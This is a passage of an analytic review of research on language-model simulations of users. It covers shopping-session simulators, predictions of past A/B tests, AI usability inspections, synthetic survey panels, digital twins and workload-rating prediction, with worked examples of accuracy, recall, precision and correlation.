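$$0.30^2+0.25^2+0.20^2+0.15^2+0.10^2=0.225$$

A model that always chose the first product would score 30%, although its simulated shoppers would show no variety. Exact matching can therefore reward variance collapse, and it counts choosing a nearly identical product as an error. An accuracy of 17% could come from a fairly good simulator or a poor one, depending on how predictable the human shoppers were.

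Tang and colleagues' whole-session rewards give partial credit for similar products. Training compares each product the simulator chooses with those in the real session at three levels of category, such as clothing, shoes and sandals. Choosing boots when the real shopper chose sandals would earn two thirds of the credit. Tang and colleagues tested their simulator, RecVerse, on sessions from an East Asian marketplace and compared it with others, including RecAgent, which works from a prompt without training on shopping logs.

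| | Real shoppers | RecVerse | RecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per session | 13.5 | 16.3 | 7.4 |
| Add-to-cart rate | 15.9% | 20.0% | 80.1% |
| Purchase rate | 13.5% | 4.9% | 64.3% |
| Category match with real choices | – | 32.6% | 38.3% |

RecAgent has the better category match partly because it puts so many products in the cart that some are bound to be of the right kind. A team that looked only at the last row would pick the less realistic simulator. RecVerse is much closer to real shoppers on most measures, but it buys only about a third as often, which is a serious fault if the aim is to predict sales. Compared with imitation alone, rewarding whole sessions improved the category match and brought click and page-view rates closer to the real ones, but moved session length, cart additions and purchases further away.

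Human judges who compared RecVerse's sessions with real ones preferred the real ones 74% of the time, compared with 98% for the best earlier simulator that also worked from screenshots. Researchers have also used simulated shoppers to rerun A/B tests with known winners, because neither realism nor next-action accuracy shows whether a simulator would identify the better of two designs.

### Simulating many past A/B tests

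Several research teams simulated A/B tests in 2026, using different kinds of simulated shopper. *SimAB* (Rieder, Schneider et al., 2026) showed agents screenshots of both designs and asked which they preferred. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli et al., 2026) used a similar method at Amazon, with personas based on customers' activity. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026), also from Amazon, modelled each agent on a real customer from the original test. Li and colleagues' SimGym agents browsed live Shopify stores. *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga et al., 2026) tested UX-1, a model that the researchers' own company, Squoosh, had fine-tuned on browsing records.

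| Study | Past tests | Correct predictions | Always choosing the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rieder and colleagues | 45 | 67% | 62% |
| Benomar and colleagues, clicks | 20 | 75% | Not reported |
| Benomar and colleagues, subscriptions | 20 | 80% | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues | 50 | 77% | Not reported |
| Hut and Masoero | 67 | 70% | 57% |
| Pasula and colleagues | 318 | 84% | 43% |

Pasula and colleagues' figures are not directly comparable with the others, because their model had to choose among three outcomes: the old page wins, the new page wins or the live test is inconclusive.

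Rieder and colleagues compare their 67% with the 50% expected from a coin flip, but the new design won 28 of the 45 tests, so always choosing it would have been right in only two fewer tests than the simulation. Some were public Wikimedia Foundation tests from 2010 and 2011, so their results might have been in the model's training data. The order in which a model is shown two designs is also known to affect its choice, and the researchers dealt with this successfully. When both images were identical, the second got 749 votes and the first 126, but alternating the order between agents made the totals almost equal.

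Hut and Masoero's 70% is harder to interpret because the live results were so noisy. They estimate that repeating the original tests with new customers would have given the same direction only 69% of the time. From that figure, I calculate that even a forecaster who knew the true direction of every effect would match the recorded results at most about 81% of the time.

 

Hut and Masoero conclude that their result is not clear evidence of a useful signal, partly because their agents tended to predict increases and most past results were increases. This may be slightly too pessimistic, because a tendency to predict increases could not alone produce an average accuracy above 57%, and the agents' 70% is about two standard errors higher. But luck remains a plausible explanation, and reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 110 tests. When Hut and Masoero sorted predictions into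 launch, reject or inconclusive, the simulation agreed with the live result 41% of the time, against 33% for random guessing.

Some results depended heavily on the setup. In Benomar and colleagues' study, the agents' accuracy on click tests ranged from 40% to 75%, depending on whether they saw the designs separately or together and whether they gave ratings or yes-or-no answers. With the best format, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 lowered accuracy across all 40 tests from 78% to 60%. The researchers chose the format using the same tests on which they reported its accuracy, so accuracy would probably be lower on new tests.

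Data about real shoppers seem to make simulations more accurate. Without personas, Benomar and colleagues' model was right on 45% of click tests and 65% of subscription tests. SimGym's accuracy fell from 77% to 51% when its agents knew only which product to look for, and to 42% when they could not remember earlier pages, often because they got stuck in loops. These comparisons are encouraging for SimGym, but its 77% has a confidence interval of 66% to 87%. If new themes had won in two thirds of the stores, always choosing the new theme would have been right about 67% of the time, which is within that range. The 77% also applies to only one group of visitors, who made up 26% of sessions.

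Selecting past tests with clear results can make prediction look easier than it is. Rieder and colleagues used tests with statistically significant results, and Benomar and colleagues started with more than 90 candidates and dropped the ambiguous ones. A team with a new design cannot know in advance whether its test will be ambiguous. Including unreliable results can also inflate a model's measured accuracy. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, found that 44% of the recorded winners in one agency's case library came from tests without significant results. A Gemini model's predictions matched these winners more often than the reliable ones, perhaps because they reflected the same assumptions about good design as the agency's.

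Pasula and colleagues kept the inconclusive tests, and UX-1 identified 55 of the 68. It was right on 84% of all the tests, the strongest result so far, compared with 51% to 62% for general-purpose models. However, the researchers do not know how many of the tested websites were also in UX-1's training data, so it might do less well on unfamiliar sites. It is also unclear how much of its advantage came from fine-tuning, because the systems differed in other ways, including how much computation they used.

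Predicting the winner is easier than predicting how much a design will help. Hut and Masoero's average error was several times the size of a typical real effect, mostly because the agents reacted too strongly. In contrast, *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) found that raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the human effect in a large set of headline tests. Hut and Masoero reduced their squared error about 77-fold on 16 tests by first comparing the agents' clicks with customers' clicks from before each experiment. But they don't report whether their method beats a forecast of no change, which also has a small error when real effects are tiny.

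### Using an imperfect prediction

Suppose a team has 100 new designs, of which 30 are better than the current page, and a simulator that classifies 70% of both good and bad designs correctly. It would recommend 21 of the 30 good designs and 21 of the 70 others. By testing those 42 with real visitors, the team would find 21 improvements with less than half the traffic needed to test all 100. If the team launched the 42 without testing them, half would be no better than the current page. Discarding the other 58 would lose nine good designs.

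The simulator may also be less accurate for the designs that interest the team most. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* explains that corrections learned from past experiments rest on assumptions that nobody can verify for a new design and that become less plausible the more the design differs from earlier ones. Pasula and colleagues suggest that a team record the simulator's predictions before live tests begin, then test some of the designs it rejected as well as those it recommended. This would show how often the recommended designs win on the team's own site and how many good designs the simulator misses.

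## Finding usability problems

An A/B test shows which of two designs does better, but a team improving a page also needs to know what is wrong with it. An expert can look for problems by inspecting the design and listing whatever seems likely to cause trouble. The best-known kind of inspection is heuristic evaluation, in which the expert checks each screen against general principles, usually Jakob Nielsen's ten, such as keeping users informed about what the system is doing.

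An expert who inspects an interface is predicting which problems users will have. The expert may notice that text is too pale to read in bright sunlight, which a test in an office would miss, but may also object to things that bother nobody. When someone gives up halfway through a checkout in a usability test, that is much more direct evidence of a problem, even if the person can't explain what went wrong.

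Researchers ask language models to imitate either an expert consultant or a user. A model acting as the consultant receives screenshots and a list of principles. A model acting as the user receives a persona and a task, and researchers treat its complaints and failures as signs of usability problems.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose researchers watch many customers use a checkout page and find ten problems. A model lists 12 problems, and six of them match.

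| | Customers had this problem | Customers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model listed it | 6 hits | 6 false alarms |
| Model did not list it | 4 misses | Not countable |

Recall is the share of real problems that the model found, and precision is the share of its list that was real:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{6}{6+4}=60\%\qquad\text{precision}=\frac{6}{6+6}=50\%$$

The last cell has no number because nobody can count all the problems that a page doesn't have.

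These percentages don't measure severity. One of the four missed problems might stop customers from paying because they never see an error message. The percentages also depend on how finely the analyst divides the problems. If the analyst splits one hit into three smaller ones, recall rises to 67%, even though the model has found nothing new.

Compiling a complete reference list of usability problems is harder than calculating scores from it. A report counted as a "false alarm" might describe a problem that the next customer would have had. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by planting defects in software and counting how many an agent finds. Anthropic's Opus model submitted 237 reports when it ran inside Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and 383 in a simpler setup. The 237 reports had both higher recall and higher precision, so reducing false alarms need not mean missing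 more defects. But planted defects are a poor guide to the many usability problems that occur in software that works exactly as its designers intended.

### A model as the inspector

*Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) compared GPT-4 with experienced designers on two phone apps, one for renting a home and one for learning a language. GPT-4 received screenshots of someone doing four tasks in each app and checked them against Nielsen's ten principles. Five freelance designers inspected each app from the same screenshots.

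To build the reference list, the researchers pooled everything GPT-4 and the designers reported, then added the findings of five trained research assistants. They merged duplicates and rated each item's severity from 0 (not a problem) to 4 (a catastrophe). Removing the items rated 0 left 133 problems for the rental app and 113 for the language app.

| | GPT-4 | Five experts combined |
|---|---|---|
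| Rental app, problems found | 73% | 57% |
| Language app, problems found | 77% | 63% |
| Non-problems reported, both apps | 95 | 9 |
| Precision, both apps | 66% | 94% |
| Problems spanning several screens | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Problems rated as catastrophes | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The precision figures follow from the paper's counts. On average, a single expert found only 17% or 18% of the problems, far fewer than GPT-4.

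The comparison was not quite equal, however. The prompt required GPT-4 to find at least two problems for each principle in each of four tasks, or at least 80 items per app, regardless of how many problems the app had. A quota like this tends to raise recall and lower precision, and GPT-4's results fit that pattern. The example instructions for the experts set no minimum, and the $30 each expert earned may have limited how long they looked. More than half of the problems on the reference list were cosmetic. Without those, GPT-4 found 71% and the experts 60%, a smaller lead than on the full list.

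Nobody observed people using either app, and the researchers decided from screenshots what counted as a problem. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 could produce most of what a group of trained inspectors would accept as a problem, but not that any of the 246 problems ever troubled a user. This is a useful result, but it is easier to achieve than finding problems that users actually have.

GPT-4 was good at noticing details of layout, such as uneven spacing, but poor at noticing inconsistencies between screens. In the language app, it missed an expert's finding that the words "courses", "collections", "lessons" and "sessions" were used inconsistently across screens. It also found fewer problems than the experts with users' control over the app, such as being able to undo or leave. These weaknesses matter because when people get lost in an app, it is usually while moving between screens.

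Many of its false alarms came from misreading the screen. It flagged the phone's own Wi-Fi icon as a problem with the rental app. It also flagged the button for returning to the list of homes as too prominent, but the designers had made it prominent on purpose, and following this advice would have made the app worse.

Zhong and colleagues repeated the inspection over three months in 2024 and from two accounts, and the results varied little. GPT-4 found an average of 70% of the rental app's problems and 75% of the language app's. The researchers also report that repeat runs reproduced about 94% of the first run's findings. That figure is hard to interpret because, for the rental app, they calculated it from all 182 items in the pooled list, and GPT-4's first run had contributed only 140 of those.

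GPT-4's stability is a disadvantage here because five runs would mostly repeat the same hits, misses and false alarms. Five experts together found about three times as many problems as one expert, because each noticed different things. Switching models did not help either. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found between 57% and 59% of the problems and added no valid ones to the reference list. All three models are now old, so newer ones may not make the same mistakes.

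### Checking an inspection against users

*Does GenAI Make Usability Testing Obsolete?* (2024) provides the comparison with users that Zhong and colleagues' study lacks. Its tool, UX-LLM, gave GPT-4 Turbo a screenshot of each screen in an iPhone app, the code behind the screen and a short description of the user's task. The researchers tried it on a quiz app and a to-do app. Separately, ten people tested each app while thinking aloud, and two experts reviewed both apps before seeing the model's list of problems.

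One expert judged 61% of UX-LLM's 49 predictions to be correct, and the other judged 66% to be correct. UX-LLM found 35% to 38% of the problems identified by any method. It did somewhat better on the 25 problems that came up in the user tests, finding about 12 of them, while the experts found about 15.

Fewer than a third of UX-LLM's predictions matched anything in the user tests, but many of the rest were not mistakes. For example, the quiz app gave no sign that it was loading, which would confuse someone with a slow connection. All the participants had fast connections, so none ran into this. UX-LLM could find the problem because its input included the code. However, it examined one screen at a time and, like GPT-4 in the other study, missed problems that involved several screens.

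Experts also disagree about what counts as a problem, which makes any precision figure rather uncertain. Both experts accepted 21 of UX-LLM's predictions, and another 16 were accepted by only one. One of these was a missing label on the quiz's progress bar, but the other expert thought people would understand the bar without it. *Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found similar disagreement. A model reported 148 issues in 16 online tools for customising products, and three reviewers all gave the same verdict on only 54% of its issue descriptions.

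### SimUser

SimUser, published in 2024, was an early attempt to simulate the user instead of the inspector. It used GPT-4 in two roles. In one, GPT-4 described the app screen by screen, based on the app's code and a model of what would catch the eye. In the other, it played a person with particular eyesight, experience and habits. The simulated person stated what it expected to see before each screen, then commented on how the screen differed. The developers added this step because GPT-4 otherwise tended to find every design satisfactory.

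SimUser's developers compared it with 24 university students and 24 older people, who each tried two versions of a simple running app on a smartwatch. They ran SimUser ten times for each combination of group and version, using personas based on information from the participants. They calculated how much of what people said and did also appeared in the simulated sessions. *AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) summarises the overlap with problems reported by real users as 35.7% to 100%, depending on the group and kind of problem.

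The overall overlap was 80%, but this overstates how well SimUser identified usability problems. Almost half of the human data described how people looked at the screen and which buttons they pressed, and SimUser matched 93% of that. For comments about usability, the overlap was 68%, with 79% for the older people and 58% for the students. The lowest score, 35.7%, was for students' comments on how they operated one version of the app. Students suggested features such as custom gestures, which SimUser rarely did. Eight students also said they would hate the watch to make sounds in public, while SimUser tended to suggest more sounds and vibrations.

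All these percentages measure recall, so false alarms do not lower them. About 45% of SimUser's feedback matched nothing any participant had said. Some of it seemed sensible, such as when a simulated older person with high blood pressure asked for emergency help, but the developers warned that so much extra feedback could hide the useful comments. Pooling ten runs can only increase the overlap, but it also makes the list longer.

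After each person had used the app, a researcher went back through the screens with them and helped them identify problems. SimUser was therefore partly matching what people say when asked to criticise a design, not just where they got stuck. It missed confusing steps that students pointed out on three screens of one version, and a designer would particularly want to know about those.

### UXAgent

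*UXAGENT* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that runs simulated users on a real website to help researchers try out a usability study before recruiting anyone. The system writes personas and simplifies web pages in much the same way as AGENT A/B, which reused its agents.

Each agent runs two loops at once. The fast loop reads the page, plans a step and acts. The slow loop reflects on what has happened so far and produces stray thoughts to imitate a wandering mind. Both loops share a memory, which ranks earlier observations by how recent, important and relevant they are. After a session, the researcher can watch a recording, read the agent's reasoning or interview the agent in a chat window.

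To evaluate the system, Lu and colleagues gave five UX researchers the data from 60 agents that had tried to buy a jacket on a mock shopping site. Each researcher spent about 40 minutes examining the data as if planning a study. They said the agents were "not like real humans", partly because the recorded thoughts were so detailed, but they still called the data "very helpful". Their average ratings were more lukewarm, at 3.4 out of 5 for helpfulness and 3.0 for realism. One researcher noticed that the planned study recorded only the number of actions, and suggested recording the types of action too. A rehearsal can reveal this kind of flaw even if the agents behave unrealistically.

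The evaluation cannot show whether UXAgent finds usability problems. No people did the jacket task for comparison, so there are no hits, misses or false alarms to count. The agents also worked from text without images or styling, so a pale grey button on a white background would be as obvious to them as any other. Lu and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and say that the agents should not replace human participants.

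The sessions also contained many patterns that were easy to misread. One researcher began comparing agents by their first names, which the system had invented. Lu and colleagues write that spending increased with income, but the averages from the poorest group to the richest were $28, $16, $55, $41 and $75. With only about 12 agents in each group, these differences could easily be noise.

### Comparisons from 2026

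*AI Personas for UX Research in Large Scale Retail*, a 2026 workshop paper by Sharma, Phatak and two colleagues at Walmart, compared simulated users with people in moderated tests at the company. The researchers showed 16 AI personas a "Quick Add with AI" button for a shopping cart and asked them the questions that human participants had answered. The human benchmark covered 150 people. Both groups said they worried that the feature would add the wrong brand, wanted to approve items themselves and were unsure how the button differed from ordinary search.

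The personas sometimes assumed they knew how the feature worked when people did not. They also gave reasoned objections where people said things like "This feels strange", and they could not reproduce the pauses and rereading that a moderator would notice. These differences are serious in a usability test, because the researcher is often looking for people who misunderstand a button. The agreement between personas and people is also less impressive than it sounds, because one question directly asked what would discourage people from using the button. The paper reports shared themes but doesn't count hits or false alarms.

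Sharma and colleagues argue that a few personas are enough, based on an old formula for usability tests:

$$P=1-(1-L)^n$$

In the formula $P = 1 - (1 - L)^n$, $P$ is the share of problems that $n$ participants find, and $L$ is the share that one participant finds. If $L$ is 31%, five people find 84% of the problems. But the formula holds only if each new participant could find any of the problems, and personas that run on one model may all miss the same ones. If the model can never notice 40% of the problems, and each persona finds 31% of the others, five personas find 51% of the total and a thousand find 60%, which is the most that any number of personas could find.

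Arends and Winkelmann, in *Towards Realistic Artificial User-Guided Usability Test Executions Using GenAI*, found that agents that operate a website themselves face a tension between completing the task and behaving like the persona. An agent skilled enough to use the site may complete a step that would stop a beginner. A less skilled agent may fail because it clicked in the wrong place for technical reasons, and the frustration it reports would then not be evidence of a design problem. No study from 2026 seems to have compared the problems such an agent lists with recorded human sessions and counted both the problems it missed and the false alarms.

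### Simulation as a first pass

The best argument for using these tools is that many teams would otherwise test nothing until late in development. In *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model suggested fixes based on screen recordings, and participants said this reduced their workload even when they had found the issues themselves. Human validation is still necessary, according to the paper. One student developer who tried UX-LLM said even its wrong suggestions were useful because they made the team reconsider its decisions.

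He and colleagues tested a first pass by simulated users on a larger scale. In AppLooper, simulated users try each version of an app while a coding agent is building it, and other agents test it for faults and check whether it meets the owner's requirements. Thirty owners each commissioned an app from both AppLooper and a simpler system with a single evaluator. Twenty preferred the AppLooper version, three preferred the other and seven rated them about the same. But AppLooper used about 11 times as much input text and typically took 18 hours instead of one, and the study can't separate the effect of the simulated users from that of the other agents. He and colleagues also asked only the owners to judge the apps, not the people who were meant to use them.

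In Zhong and colleagues' study, GPT-4 produced 95 non-problems and 17 duplicates across two apps. At three minutes each, a designer would spend between five and six hours discarding them, which is a nuisance but costs less than recruiting participants. Sorting the output becomes harder with hundreds of simulated sessions. In *UXCascade*, Holter, Koh and colleagues (2026) built a tool to group such feedback by persona and issue because useful findings were getting lost.

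False alarms do more harm when a team acts on them. *UXBench* (2026) therefore scores a model's report by having a separate agent make the recommended changes and measuring whether the interface improves. This penalises bad advice that would not affect a simple count of matching problems, but the measurement still needs to agree with what people experience.

A model's list of usability problems doesn't show which problems the model missed, and the clicks that Kuric and colleagues simulated had the same limitation. Missed problems matter more if the team uses the list instead of testing with real users. Suppose a checkout page has ten problems, of which the test would find eight and the model six. Using both would leave about one problem undiscovered, compared with two for the test alone, provided that they don't tend to miss the same problems. But if a short list persuades the team to cancel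 the test, four would remain.

A team with time for only a few human sessions could use them where the models have done worst. It could watch first-time users attempt a whole task across several screens, without explaining how anything works, rather than ask participants to comment on single screens.

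## Survey answers and workload ratings

A survey question should suit a language model better than a usability test does, because it involves no page to view or navigate. Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents*, published in October 2026, tested this with a single open question. The consultancy had already asked 604 technology and design professionals to name the field that involves learning about people's needs and experiences and turning that into recommendations for a product or service. It then asked the same question of 120 synthetic participants on the Synthetic Users platform, which generated a profile for each one, including a job, age, location and personality traits.

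About 70% of the people and 84% of the synthetic participants used a term related to UX. The original survey was meant to find out whether another name had replaced UX, and both sets of answers show that none had. A team asking only that question would have reached the right conclusion from the simulation alone.

The synthetic answers were less varied. Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written article about the study, counts about a dozen different labels from the synthetic participants and more than 50 from the people. Part of this difference comes from sample size. A label that only one of the 604 people used has a 20% chance of appearing in a random group of 120. If 40 of 50 human labels came from one person each, a group of 120 people would produce about 18 labels. The simulation probably lost some variety, and counting the labels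 in random groups of 120 people would show how much.

The human sample was also biased, because Nielsen Norman Group recruited some participants through its own channels, which attract people who know UX vocabulary. The share of all professionals who use UX terms is therefore probably below 70%, which would make the simulation's error larger than 14 percentage points.

The platform, which simulates interviews, also reworded the question. It sometimes asked about "people's needs, behaviors, and experiences", although the original did not mention behaviour. UX researchers often describe their work as studying behaviour, so the extra word may have made "UX" a more likely answer. The researchers running the study could not control the wording, so they could not measure its effect.

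Small changes in question wording or answer order can affect how models respond. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, found that slightly rewording 30 moral scenarios from earlier research significantly reduced the similarity between human and model ratings, by an amount that varied between models. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of two Claude models' answers to US survey questions. Rerunning the same prompt changed only 1% to 3%.

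Repeating a simulation would not reveal such an error if every run shared it. Jahn and colleagues surveyed people and synthetic samples from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. According to *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), the synthetic samples could become very good at reproducing their own answers without becoming equally good at reproducing people's answers.

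### Differences between customer segments

Nielsen Norman Group's simulation was most misleading about product managers. Pipeline Mag reports that 93% of synthetic product managers used UX terms, compared with 44% of real ones. A company that relied on the simulation to write a job advert for product managers would wrongly assume that nearly all of them use these terms.

Chen and colleagues mostly found that models exaggerated the differences between groups, whereas the simulation above made one group look too much like the others. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real people from two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries, and had the models answer 26 of the surveys' questions. They then calculated how much of the variation in answers each characteristic explained, from 0% (it doesn't help predict the answer) to 100% (it completely determines the answer).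 Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60% to 69% for the models.

Chen and colleagues also calculated what a team would conclude if it were looking for the segment with the strongest attitude. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering one profile at a time:

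| | US survey | International survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap between segments, relative to people | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
| Wrong segment at the top | 50% | 72% |

In 28% of comparisons on the international survey, simulated segments differed by at least 25 points where real segments differed by no more than 10. In one case, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should provide for everyone, while the simulated gap was 74 points.

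These figures may overstate the problem somewhat. Chen and colleagues took the human gaps from the full surveys, which had thousands of respondents, but the simulated gaps from about 100 profiles per question, or about 14 per group if divided evenly among seven political categories. If seven groups of that size had identical views on a question that splits evenly, chance alone would typically put about 35 points between the highest and lowest groups. Simulated answers vary less than human ones within a group, so chance probably added less than that here, but a human sample of the same size would have been a fairer benchmark. Chance cannot explain the largest errors, because with seven equally sized groups and 100 respondents it would make politics appear to explain about 6% of the variation, not 67%.

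The share of wrong top segments also needs careful reading, because some errors matter less than others. In every political category, between 13% and 24% of real Americans had a great deal of confidence in banks, so picking the wrong category as the most confident would do a team little harm. But a team that believed the issue sharply divides customers could end up building a separate product for each side.

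*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, also reports exaggeration. Synthetic respondents tended to overstate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal. Pew used digital twins, so the problem isn't limited to prompts with only a few demographic details. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

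Variance collapse could make a simulation overstate or understate the difference between groups. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer design A over design B. If the simulation gives everyone their own group's most common answer, the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 100. Now suppose 90% of designers call a job "UX", while 44% of product managers do and the rest use many different names. "UX" is the most common answer in both groups, so the same simulation shrinks the gap from 46 points to zero.

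This can't be the whole explanation. When Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of each answer instead of one answer, the overall distributions came much closer to the human ones, but Sonnet 4.6's answers were still tied to demographics about as strongly as before. Pipeline Mag suggests that models may understate differences between jobs while overstating those between social identities. This is possible, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to show it.

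Some teams try to correct a synthetic panel by weighting its members to match their real customers. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, explain why this can fail. A panel may contain the wrong mix of customers, or it may give the wrong answers for customers of a given kind. Suppose 40% of a shop's customers are young, and 30% of young customers and 10% of older ones would buy a product. Overall, 18% would buy. A synthetic panel is 70% young, and it puts buying at 50% among the young and 10% among the rest:

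$$0.7\times50\%+0.3\times10\%=38\%$$

Weighting the panel to the right mix gives

$$0.4\times50\%+0.6\times10\%=26\%$$

which is closer to 18% but still too high. The gap between young and older customers is 40 points instead of 20, and weighting by age doesn't change it at all.

A good overall match with human data is weak evidence that a simulation reproduces differences between demographic groups. Tigre and Souto cite research on 57 consumer surveys in which simulated purchase intentions reached about 90% of the maximum correlation the human data would allow. The simulation still did not consistently reproduce differences by gender, region or ethnicity.

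Pipeline Mag recommends checking a segment difference with a small human sample. Chen and colleagues took their human results from the full surveys, and the figure of about 100 respondents per question that Pipeline Mag cites is the number of profiles they gave the models. With 50 people in each of two segments, the margin of error for the difference between them can be about 20 points. A sample of that size is large enough to catch an error like the one for product managers, but too small to establish whether a 10-point difference exists.

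### Digital twins

Demographic profiles leave out much of what distinguishes people, since two product managers of the same age and income can want different things. Digital twins are meant to supply the missing detail. In Park and colleagues' study, an AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life story and their views on social issues. The participants also answered surveys, took a personality test and played economic games for real money, then repeated these measures two weeks later.

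Twins that used the interviews alone matched 69.4% of people's answers to a long-running attitude survey. Those that used people's other survey answers matched 69.3%, and those that used both matched 72.8%. Twins that used a short self-description written by the participant matched only 59.7%, about the same as always choosing the sample's most common answer. This is discouraging for tools that rely on a paragraph of biography, especially an invented one.

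The added detail did not reduce error in the economic games, where the twins' average error was 0.29, compared with 0.27 for simulations given only demographics. Both tended to choose more rationally than people did. But the added detail roughly halved seven other known distortions, including the tendency to tie people's attitudes too closely to their ideology.

*Twin-2K-500* used questionnaires instead of interviews. Its participants answered more than 500 questions, which took them about two and a half hours. Peng and colleagues later invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and had their twins answer the same questions. The headline results of these projects look hard to reconcile:

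| Study | Raw accuracy | Relative to the human ceiling | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, 2024 version | – | 85% | – |
| Park and colleagues, 2026 revision | 72.8% | 92% | 0.64 |
| *Twin-2K-500* | 72% | 88% | – |
| Peng and colleagues | 74.8% | – | 0.20 |

The widely quoted 85%, which Hullman and colleagues also cite, means that the twins matched people 85% as often as people matched themselves, not that 85% of the answers were right. For the raw accuracy figures in the table, Park and colleagues counted exact matches, while Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. The 0.64 is an estimate for survey questions with ordered answers, on which people's own answers correlated at 0.76 over two weeks.

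A score of 85% is compatible with a weak correlation even on a single question. Suppose 100 people say whether they would use a new feature, and their simulated twins answer the same question.

| | Person says yes | Person says no |
|---|---|---|
| Twin says yes | 74 | 16 |
| Twin says no | 6 | 4 |

The twins are right for 78 people. Suppose that 92 of the 100 people give the same answer when asked again. The relative accuracy is then

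$$\frac{78}{92}=85\%$$

Most of these matches occur simply because most people say yes. A correlation removes that advantage by testing whether the twins that say no belong to the people who say no. For a two-by-two table, it is

$$r=\frac{74\times4-16\times6}{\sqrt{80\times20\times90\times10}}=0.17$$

The twins identified only four of the 20 people who would not use the feature. If a team replaced every twin's answer with "yes", accuracy would rise to 80% and relative accuracy to 87%, but the team would not identify any of those 20 people.

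Correlation can also improve while accuracy hardly changes. On one question about feeling a lack of control, Peng and colleagues found that full twins' answers correlated with people's at 0.56, compared with 0.11 for demographic profiles. Accuracy was 0.907 for the twins and 0.892 for the profiles. The twins were much better at ranking people from low to high, but their ratings were about as far from people's own as the profiles' ratings were. A team could use such twins to decide whom to interview first, but not to estimate how strongly those people feel.

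Across all outcomes, the difference in accuracy between full twins and demographic profiles was not statistically significant (74.8% against 74.6%), though the full twins' answers correlated more strongly with people's (0.20 against 0.15). The researchers roughly estimated that the average answer from all the twins contained about as much error as the average from ten real people, so a team that needs only an average might do better to ask 30 customers.

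The choice of questions probably also contributes to the difference from Park and colleagues' results. Park and colleagues asked about stable attitudes to politics, religion and family, and their interviews covered related topics, although they removed questions that overlapped too closely. Peng and colleagues included new material, such as unfamiliar stories and job adverts, which is more like showing customers a new product. Their twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to accept a preselected option, in a famous experiment that was probably in the model's training text, but failed to reproduce the effect in a new experiment.

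Some of the errors would matter especially to a technology company. The twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than people were, found targeted advertising less intrusive and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. Most of these results came from GPT-4.1, but Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and performance remained modest at best. Park and colleagues raised accuracy to 75.2% by fine-tuning an open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, but this method first requires a large human study of the same questions.

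### What the reviews find

Lewis and Sauro's review of 12 papers also found more support for correlation between simulated and human answers than for matching averages or variation. On correlation, they counted four encouraging findings and one discouraging finding. On whether averages or percentages matched, four were encouraging and seven were discouraging. None of the three findings on variation was encouraging. One of the papers tried to replicate 14 classic social science studies with GPT-3.5. Three replicated, five failed, and six produced answers that varied too little to analyse.

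These counts are a poor estimate of how often a current simulation would succeed, because they weigh weak and strong findings equally and most of the papers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or other models from the same period. Lewis and Sauro's practical advice is less dated. They consider simulation most promising for questions whose answers are already known and stable, where a model is mainly a convenient way to search old data. Whether most professionals call a job UX is arguably such a question.

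*Synthetic Participants Generated by Large Language Models*, a review of 182 studies, groups the problems into four kinds: models process information differently from people, distort the pattern of answers, seem more believable than they are, and repeat material from their training. The review reports modest gains from using different models, prompts and ways of modelling participants. It proposes treating synthetic participants as something like a heuristic, a quick rule that is useful in some situations and misleading in others.

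Park and colleagues' 2026 revision is a partial exception to that conclusion. Adding interviews and surveys to the prompt raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points over demographics alone, which is more than a modest gain, but the interviews and surveys took each person over two hours.

### Workload ratings

Most of the studies in these reviews concern opinions or judgements that people can give without having used anything. A workload rating, however, should describe what a task was like, so the model has to predict the rating without having experienced the task. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), developed at NASA in the 1980s. After finishing a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well they performed, how much effort they made and how frustrated they felt. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and many researchers simply add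 the six ratings, for a total between 0 and 600.

In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could predict these ratings. They recruited 162 people and gave each person one of three tasks: writing an email based on an attachment, buying items from a mock online shop, or solving a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Everyone did an ordinary version of their task and two harder ones. One made the task itself more complex. For example, the shop ran out of single drinks, so people had to work out that they could buy a pack of four. The other presented the task poorly. The shop showed product names only when people moved the mouse over a picture, and labelled sizes with numbers they had to look up in a separate guide.

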